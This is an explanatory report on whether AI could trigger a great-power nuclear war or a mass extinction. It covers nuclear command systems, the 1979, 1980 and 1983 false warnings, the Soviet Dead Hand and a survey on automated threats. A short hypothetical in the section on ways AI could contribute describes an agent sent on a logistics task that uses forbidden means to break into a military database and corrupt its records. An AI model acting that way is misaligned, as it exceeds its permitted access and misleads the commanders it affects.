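# Could AI Start a World War or Cause a Mass Extinction of Plants and Animals?

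## What the two catastrophes are and how AI could contribute

Researchers and officials worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could help start a war between great powers, perhaps a nuclear one. A separate worry is that AI could help wipe out a large share of the world's plant and animal species. A nuclear war would harm wild species far from the fighting if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere and caused nuclear winter, a global cooling and darkening. Otherwise the two catastrophes have different causes and face different obstacles, and an AI system able to bring about a war would not necessarily be able to bring about a mass extinction.

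### World war and escalation

A world war here means direct fighting between the forces of several great powers. Arming or advising smaller states that do the fighting does not count. A world war need not involve nuclear weapons, and both world wars of the twentieth century began without them. A nuclear exchange between two regional rivals would be a catastrophe but not a world war.

Such a war could grow out of a smaller one through escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity or extent, such as a move from conventional to nuclear weapons. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose, but they can also do so inadvertently, when a deliberate act affects the opponent in a way nobody foresaw. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a recent case that came close in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In May 2025, India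 attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Pakistan could have interpreted the strikes as an attempt to disarm it. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, and the conflict was brief.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. These estimates have become harder to check because New START, the treaty under which the United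 States and Russia declared their long-range deployments, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

### What counts as a mass extinction

A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of all species in a geologically short time, but the threshold is a matter of convention. In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, the evolutionary ecologist John Wiens gives a common figure of at least 75% of species lost in each of the five known mass extinctions, including the one that killed the non-avian dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* (Kaiho, 2022) defines a major mass extinction as the loss of more than 60% of animal species and a minor one as a loss of 20–50%, but elsewhere it counts any loss above 10% as a mass extinction. Because the threshold can be anywhere from 10% to 75%, a forecast's percentage is more informative than its use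 of the term.

Recorded losses are far below all of these thresholds. Kaiho puts them at about 1% of species on land and 0% in the seas. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports 989 extinct species on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of species' status. That is about 0.6% of the 163,022 species assessed. Popular Science's *Are we in a sixth mass extinction?* reports about 0.1% from nearly the same count because it divides by all known species. These counts are incomplete, since assessors have covered only 3% of arthropod genera, for instance, and undescribed insects can disappear without being recorded. Still, losing 75% of the assessed species would mean about 122,000 extinctions, compared with the roughly one thousand recorded so far.

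Far more species are threatened than have gone extinct. The Namibian's *Nearly 50 000 species now face extinction* reports that 48,646 of 172,620 assessed species, or 28%, are threatened. If all of them died out, the loss would fall within Kaiho's minor range, well below his major one.

Some biologists nonetheless hold that a sixth mass extinction is under way. Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich told CNN that the Earth is losing species and genera (groups of closely related species) much faster than at any other point in the last million years. They argue from the speed of the losses, while Wiens argues from the total, so they disagree partly about what "mass extinction" should mean. They also disagree about the facts, since Wiens and Saban find that extinctions of whole genera peaked around 1900 and have slowed since. The total is the more useful measure for judging a sudden catastrophe.

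Many animals can die without any species going extinct. If a disaster killed 99.9% of a species with a billion members, a million would survive and the species might well recover. A war or an epidemic could therefore kill billions of animals and cause few extinctions, and human extinction would itself add only one species to the count. Small populations confined to one place are far more vulnerable. Of the genera that Wiens and Saban count as extinct, 76% had lived only on islands, where invasive species are the main cause of extinction. A newly arrived predator on one island can wipe out a whole species.

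### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, carry the leader's decision and transmit launch orders. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for US legislators, cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Their work has five steps.

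1. Detection. Satellites with infrared sensors watch for missile launches, and radars on the ground track what is coming. Together with the computers that report their findings to commanders, they make up the early-warning system.
2. Assessment. Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack. The American system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is less likely to pass for an attack. Senior officials then confer over secure lines.
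3. Decision. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs no agreement from Congress or the military. The choice includes prepared plans, a new plan if time allows, and waiting.
4. Transmission of the order. The president proves his identity with a personal code. The Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then send short encrypted messages over several radio and satellite channels at once. Very-low-frequency radio reaches submarines under water.
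5. Launch. Crews check that the order is genuine. Two authorised people must confirm it and act, and most American weapons also carry electronic locks that need a valid code.

The account of the last two steps comes mainly from *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Hays stresses that the design puts human checks at every critical point and that the electronic locks deliberately slow the process.

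A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority. If the president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, all five steps have to happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

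A president does not have to answer that quickly, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and missiles on submarines might survive a first strike. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the option to respond quickly is. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War, while defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. That reply is convincing in quiet times but less so in a crisis, when commanders already half expect an attack and may take an ambiguous signal as confirmation.

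It is hard to establish how much AI these systems already contain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its NC3. Nine months later, Kristensen and Korda wrote that AI now clearly contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. The two statements may differ mostly in what they count as AI in NC3. Kristensen and Korda assume that the software is mainly used to predict maintenance needs, run training simulators and do routine monitoring of forces, and that it is not used for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Secrecy keeps outsiders from testing that assumption.

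### Four ways AI could contribute

Much of the present concern is about language models, such as the one that powers ChatGPT. These are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, reason in words and play a role that a user gives them. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions on computers. A decision-support system is software that sorts information, proposes targets or recommends actions to a person who decides. It may contain a language model or be an older kind of program that doesn't process language.

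Such systems could contribute to a catastrophe in four ways. People could give an AI system authority to act, or it could misinform or rush the people making decisions. It could also break into other systems without permission, or help people make a weapon or an organism.

#### Authority to act

A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might let a computer launch missiles once sensors report nuclear explosions on its soil. A sensor fault could then start a nuclear war that no person had chosen. The computer can fire only if somebody connects it to the weapons and allows it to launch, and a government can refuse to do either. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy since 2022 has kept a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Shanahan ranks automated launch among the gravest risks and also among the easier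 ones to prohibit. Proving to a rival that the prohibition holds is harder. He warns that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising, even if the perception is false.

#### Misinforming or hurrying the people who decide

Even a president with sole authority over a launch can depend on software for information. In a border crisis, a fabricated video might show the other side's leader announcing an attack. Shanahan lists such deepfakes among the tools that adversaries could use. A more routine error may be more likely, such as when an analyst asks a language model to condense forty intelligence reports, the summary drops a caveat, and the mistake ends up in a briefing whose readers don't know that AI was involved. People also tend to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure, which researchers call automation bias.

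The safeguard is human judgement, supported by independent sensors. How well it works depends on conditions that a rule requiring human control does not settle. Under such a rule, a person, not a machine, must decide to use a weapon. A president who approves a recommendation in two minutes technically meets this requirement, and experts dispute how much understanding and time the person needs.

AI might also help here. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer discussions among more people. That would depend on how commanders used the extra minutes. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which may not mean giving people more time to think.

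#### Breaking into systems

An AI agent could enter computers it isn't authorised to use, either because an attacker sent it or because it used forbidden means to pursue a goal it was given. For example, an agent asked to find out why supplies are late could get into a military logistics database and corrupt the records, and commanders would then see troop and fuel movements that aren't happening.

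Physical separation limits this route. Its strongest form is an air gap, where a computer system has no connection to outside networks. Separation may be getting harder to maintain. Many parts of American NC3 used analogue technology and are only now moving to digital equipment, which Hays says brings speed and resilience along with new vulnerabilities. US law requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. But separation doesn't protect the networks and sensors outside NC3, and Shanahan points out that a very large number of these feed into it or could do so. In the logistics example, the agent does harm by misleading the people who command the missiles, without going near the missiles themselves, so protection again depends on human judgement.

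#### Helping people make a weapon or an organism

Nuclear-armed states may come to treat AI help with weapons design as routine. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and lists that among the uses with little risk. The harder case is a small group that uses a language model to supply the expertise it lacks to alter a microbe that kills wild animals. This could happen without any armed force being involved. SIPRI argues more generally, in a report on civilian AI, that advances outside the military could undermine international peace and security in many ways.

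Even with advice from a language model, somebody would still have to make the organism, and it would have to survive and spread outside a laboratory. Every disease-causing organism also has a limited host range, the set of species that it can infect. Killing off three-quarters of all species would mean killing off insects, flowering plants, fish and snails, and no single disease is known to kill across all of those groups. Losing one species of frog to a microbe would be serious, but it would add only one to the 989 recorded extinctions.

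## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Computers have already produced false warnings of a nuclear attack. The best-documented cases happened in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983. None involved a language model or anything like it, but each time officers had a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

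On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass missile attack. NORAD is the US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado that collects data from all the American warning sensors. Its computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo that a test scenario of a Soviet attack had got into the live warning display. The White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded the memo in *NORAD False Alarm*.

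*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's overview of the declassified documents, reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulated data crossed into the regular display in a way nobody could later reproduce. This corrects the popular account, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

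The display at NORAD showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. They checked the display against the sensors. The radars were working normally and detected no missiles, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches to match. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the mismatch in less than a minute because some sensors sent data to them directly. In less than six minutes the officers had firmly judged the alarm false.

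The United States had three levels of emergency telephone conference. The first connected the duty officers at four command posts, the second ("threat assessment") added senior commanders, and the third brought in the president. The November alarm reached the second level. Ten fighters took off, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

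Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in a short summary that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, and Carter could check what he said. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

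### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The chip was in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, so NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

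The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody acted. The alarm on 3 June lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Pavel Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the sequence below from official accounts that disagree on some details.

| Washington time | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
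| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; SAC's crews soon shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference |
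| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its own alert a minute later |

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that every command post rejected the data within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern expected in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

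It is therefore odd that the alarm went on for so long. Hart and Goldwater explain the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already dismissed the warning at 2:28 and again at 2:40. Brown told Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that Pacific Command had launched its airborne command post because a conference was under way. Officers who didn't believe the warning were still carrying out the procedures it had set off.

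This may also have been the night when an alarm nearly reached the president. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, and then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's overview places the call in November 1979, while Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better. Carter read a fact sheet about the June alarm two days later, according to a covering note by Brzezinski (1980).

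On 6 June the error came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's crews started their engines again, although the fault was already well known. The Pentagon's conference ended after about four minutes without reaching the second level, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes. Brown had assured Carter after the 1979 alarm that the system was fundamentally sound. Now he wrote that the new failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", though he still trusted the people who ran it.

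*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes the repairs. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate $16 million facility, stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

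### Whether Petrov prevented a war

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge overnight at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellites. Sweeney (2022) recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that the satellites signalled one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov's training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed the launches. By his own account, he telephoned his superiors two minutes later and told them the computer had failed.

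*The Man Who Saved the World*, from the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the popular view that Petrov may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. The timing makes that easy to believe, because Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that autumn under cover of a NATO exercise.

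Russian specialists have two main objections. The first is that Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to report to a higher centre, which would have checked the alarm against other sensors before anyone informed the leadership. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) makes this case, drawing on Vasily Lata, a retired general, who adds that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet connected to the system for controlling the forces. The article is polemical, calls the Western coverage propaganda, and relies heavily on Lata's letters. It is more convincing when it points out that Petrov's accounts varied, for example on whether he was allowed to use what the operators at the monitors told him.

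The other objection is that in 1983 the Soviet Union apparently did not intend to launch on a warning alone. Its forces would have absorbed a first strike and retaliated with what survived. A confirmed warning could have led the General Staff to send a preliminary command that made the forces ready, but a launch would have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Such explosions were also among the conditions for retaliation through Perimeter, the partly automatic system of the 1980s. The American nuclear strategist Bruce Blair, however, believed that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had heard that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide.

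Even if Blair was right about the leaders, the alarm could have led to war only if officers at several command centres above Petrov had believed in an attack of five missiles that no radar could detect. The claim that he alone prevented a war is therefore unconvincing. His call was still correct and took courage, and it spared those officers from having to make the same judgement during a tense autumn.

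### Why satellites are checked against radar

Infrared satellites and radars give false alarms for different reasons, so each can help check the other. A satellite detects a burning rocket motor almost at once, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Radar detects the missile itself once it is high enough, but in 1960 a radar in Greenland registered echoes from the Moon as missiles, and in October 1979 another registered a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine. A satellite would not detect a burning motor on the Moon, and a bright patch in an infrared image does not return a radar echo.

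According to the National Security Archive, the satellites of that period gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and the northern radars gave about 15. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning could therefore use up 10 to 15 minutes of the half hour before the warheads land.

Sensors also cannot establish what a launch is for, so a real launch can raise a false suspicion of attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise, and the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the resulting conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

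The false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 came from errors in the computers and communications behind the sensors, while the sensors worked correctly. Officers caught the errors because they could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a good warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because attacks are so rare. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm per 1,000 days without an attack. Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

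99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the chance that an alarm is real, but cutting the number of false alarms changes it much more. With a tenth as many false alarms, there would be about 100 in the million days, and an alarm would have a 99 ÷ (99 + 100), or roughly 50%, chance of being real.

That is a large improvement, but it also makes each remaining false alarm more convincing. An officer who knows that only one alarm in eleven is real has good reason to wait, but much less if half are. Because false alarms are ten times rarer, the overall danger still falls as long as people are less than ten times as likely to act disastrously on each one. Better sensors also reduce the risk that Brown worried about in June 1980, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

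The answer also depends on how likely officers thought an attack was before the alarm. If officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system is about 91% likely to be real by the same calculation. If their estimate is too high, they will be too confident that the alarm is real.

Radar confirmation helps a great deal in this example. Suppose satellites and radar each detect 99% of attacks and each give one false alarm per 1,000 days. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, and an alarm from both is about 99% likely to be real. But if a shared fault, such as a faulty computer that processes data from both, causes a false double alarm once in 10,000 days, the chance that a double alarm is real drops to about 49%.

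Real alarms vary in seriousness, so no single historical rate can replace the invented one. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine first-level conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and 147 more about detections that might threaten North America. Four incidents went on to the second level, and none was an attack.

### AI in missile warning

The United States already uses some AI in early warning. Participants in a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists agreed that older, rule-based AI helps to merge data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They thought the government was probably exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

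*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two current projects that aim to sort more data faster and raise fewer false alarms. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings.

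Software of this kind might well have helped in June 1980, when the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. A much simpler program that compared outgoing messages with incoming data would also have helped, and NORAD installed roughly that afterwards. The workshop's report recommends checking, before adopting AI, whether a simpler upgrade or a change of procedure would bring similar benefits at less risk.

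Training data is a harder problem. No country has ever fired a salvo of nuclear missiles at another, so there is no recording of a real attack to learn from. Engineers have plenty of examples of harmless events, and they have data from test launches, which resemble a single missile in an attack. But mass attacks have only been simulated, and software trained on simulations learns their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. Such software might have been especially easy to fool in November 1979, when the false data came from a simulation of a mass attack. The workshop participants considered AI riskiest where the stakes are high, data from real events is scarce and people have little chance to check the output. Assessing a possible mass attack within minutes meets all three conditions, although the participants considered the current merging of warning data a low-stakes use.

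People would still make the decision, but automation bias could distort it. The workshop's report cites considerable research on this bias, including findings that people follow a machine's instructions even when there are obvious reasons not to. Participants also expected human skills to fade as people leave more of the work to machines. The findings are about automation in general and do not measure how missile-warning officers behave. Agahi sees the same danger in AI-assisted targeting in conventional war.

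The Cold War alarms are more relevant here, and they give mixed evidence on whether people will overrule a computer. Petrov overruled a system whose designers took pride in leaving the assessment to computers. In June 1980, American officers also disbelieved their screens, but they kept reacting to them. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screens had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a few random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

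The twos in the missile counts of June 1980 looked like a malfunction. An AI system that received the same corrupted data might discard it, or might fit it into a plausible account of an attack that hides the inconsistencies. SAC's revised rule of comparing the warning with the sensors before acting would still be a good defence against that mistake, as long as officers can see sensor data the AI hasn't already processed.

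## Automatic nuclear retaliation and the pledges against it

The Cold War's false alarms could have led to a launch only if people had believed them. At the time, the Soviet Union was building Perimeter, a system that could order a nuclear strike after the country's leaders were dead. Some Soviet officers called it the Dead Hand. It ran on sensors, radios and fixed rules and contained nothing that people would now call AI. People still often start from Perimeter when they argue about letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because it is the best-documented attempt at automatic retaliation.

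### How Perimeter worked

Soviet commanders feared that an American first strike would kill everyone with the authority to answer it. They could have launched as soon as a warning came in, but that risked starting a war over a computer fault. With Perimeter, the leaders could wait for proof of an attack, because the missiles would launch even if the leaders died waiting.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system and with US officials who confirmed key details. Pavel Podvig explains the leadership's role on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), using notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s.

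People had to switch the system on. After a warning, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that readied the forces. Podvig writes that this command also made a launch physically possible, presumably by releasing some safety locks, and authorised the military to launch later if certain conditions held. As he understands it, nobody could launch anything without this command, and the general secretary of the Communist Party did not have sole authority over it. In Blair's account, the General Staff activates the system by sending part of the unlock codes to a special radio station near Moscow.

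The station then checked for nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the General Staff. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the land-based missiles, said in a 1992 interview that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would have triggered the system (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). An earthquake alone should therefore not have set it off, but when the interviewer asked about this, Korobushin said only that the system was off and would be activated in a crisis. Podvig considers confirmed explosions a necessary condition for launch, and lost contact with the leadership probably necessary too.

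If the conditions held, the station assembled a launch order with unlock codes and sent it by low-frequency radio to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets launched automatically and flew over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles below would have fired without any action by their crews.

According to Blair, the Soviet Union rehearsed the whole chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which launched a command rocket. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary missile test. The communications therefore worked at least once, but Blair does not describe any test of how well the sensors would recognise an attack.

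Requiring both a detected explosion and a broken communications link makes a mistaken launch less likely only if one can occur without the other. In peacetime, a mistaken launch would have required a false reading and a communications fault at the same time. In a crisis, a single unauthorised warhead or an accident with a Soviet weapon near the command post could have caused a real explosion and cut the link at the same moment, and the system could not have distinguished this from the start of an all-out attack. Podvig thinks the Soviet arrangements could probably have withstood an accidental launch of a few missiles without triggering a response. That is plausible as long as the leaders survived and stayed in contact.

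### Whether anybody still had to decide

The accounts disagree about what happened after the sensors detected an attack and before the order went out. Korobushin said nobody needed to push a button. Blair describes a small team that carried out mechanical procedures while everything else was automatic. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official could presumably have refused, as Petrov refused to trust his satellites in 1983. A team with only mechanical tasks would have had less reason to think the decision was theirs.

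Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff, went further and denied that the automatic trigger had ever entered service. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), he said that the Soviets had explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted their development. Several of his colleagues said that the trigger was in place but would be activated only in a crisis.

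Korobushin was closer to the equipment, which makes his account more credible. But the record of his interview is a summary one of the researchers wrote from notes. Korobushin was also explaining why an American strategy of limited strikes would have been futile, so he had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable. The witnesses may also have been describing different systems. According to Rijmenants (2010), the Central Committee adviser Vitalii Kataev described two trigger systems for the command rockets, of which the Dead Hand was only one. Danilevich may have been talking about a version that involved no people. The evidence for the command rockets and the preliminary command is fairly good, but it does not settle whether an officer had to make a decision.

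Korobushin's testimony also complicates the explanation that Perimeter let leaders wait. He said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected enemy launches. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites from Moscow, so the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire in time. Khromov, however, insisted that the order could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If Korobushin was right about what the leaders would have done, Perimeter was a backup for leaders who meant to fire before the warheads landed.

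There is less evidence about the present system. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernising it and kept it on combat alert. The command rockets, at least, have modern successors. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces noted a reported test of one, the Sirena-M, in June 2022 and the deployment of new command missiles at Yur'ya that August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) lists three launchers there as active and non-nuclear.

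A command rocket can relay an order from either a president or a machine, so these launchers do not show that an automatic trigger still exists. Podvig sees no reason for the basic principles of Russian command to have changed since Soviet times, but he says outsiders don't really know whether Russia would now launch on a warning. Claims that Perimeter is switched on or uses AI today are guesses.

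### The case for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise this line of argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a government less time to respond. An attacker might therefore hope to kill the leaders or cripple NC3 before any order went out, and a system certain to retaliate would remove that hope.

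The defence analyst Peter Singer (not the philosopher) thinks no government would adopt automatic launch, but he agrees that there would be little time to respond to an attack. He writes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that hypersonic glide weapons can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer than ballistic missiles before anyone detects them, though they are not much faster. He says this leaves less than ten minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response.

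The designer would have to choose what triggers the system. If it launched on a warning, false alarms like those described in the previous section could trigger it, with no officer to call NORAD and check. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter apparently did, would avoid most of those errors. But the shorter warning time would then matter much less, and retaliation would depend on whether enough missiles and communications survived the attack. A government can make both more likely to survive without giving a computer the power to launch.

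Software failures in other fields count against automating nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the flight-control software responsible for fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the automated trading that wiped out around a trillion dollars of stock-market value within minutes in 2010, before the market recovered. Hacking is another danger, because an outsider might try to trigger the system, and an enemy planning a first strike would want to disable it.

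The American case for automatic retaliation is also weaker than the Soviet one was. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union could not rely on detecting an attack with two kinds of sensor and had to assume that warheads might land before its leaders had decided what to do. The United States has both kinds of sensor and keeps submarines in reserve. It has also had a human version of the Dead Hand. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had the authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegating this authority risks an officer acting without good reason, but an officer can at least doubt the evidence.

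### Automation as a threat

A secret system can't deter an enemy, though it can reassure the government that owns it. Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned with a government that would announce its system and use it for blackmail. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A computer would not factor that in unless somebody programmed it to. Handing it the decision can therefore make the threat more believable, just as throwing the steering wheel out of the car does in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

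To test this, they surveyed 117 British members of parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public. The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

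In the human version of the threat, Putin had given the order to the Russian military and would make the final decision. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated one the system was already on. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

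| Effect of automation, compared with the human version | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
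| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the human one. That survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this statement from the later surveys because a real system might well include an override, but the effect on the public's beliefs remained.

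The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so chose the safer course. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought voters would be more likely to excuse them for backing down from an unprecedented machine. The survey did not test either explanation.

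A gap of nine points in a group of 117 is about ten people. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in fifty. Few of these MPs would have a direct say in a real crisis, and none faced the military advice, allied pressure or fear that would come with one. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for because they read both versions side by side, although previous research suggests this is less of a problem than it sounds.

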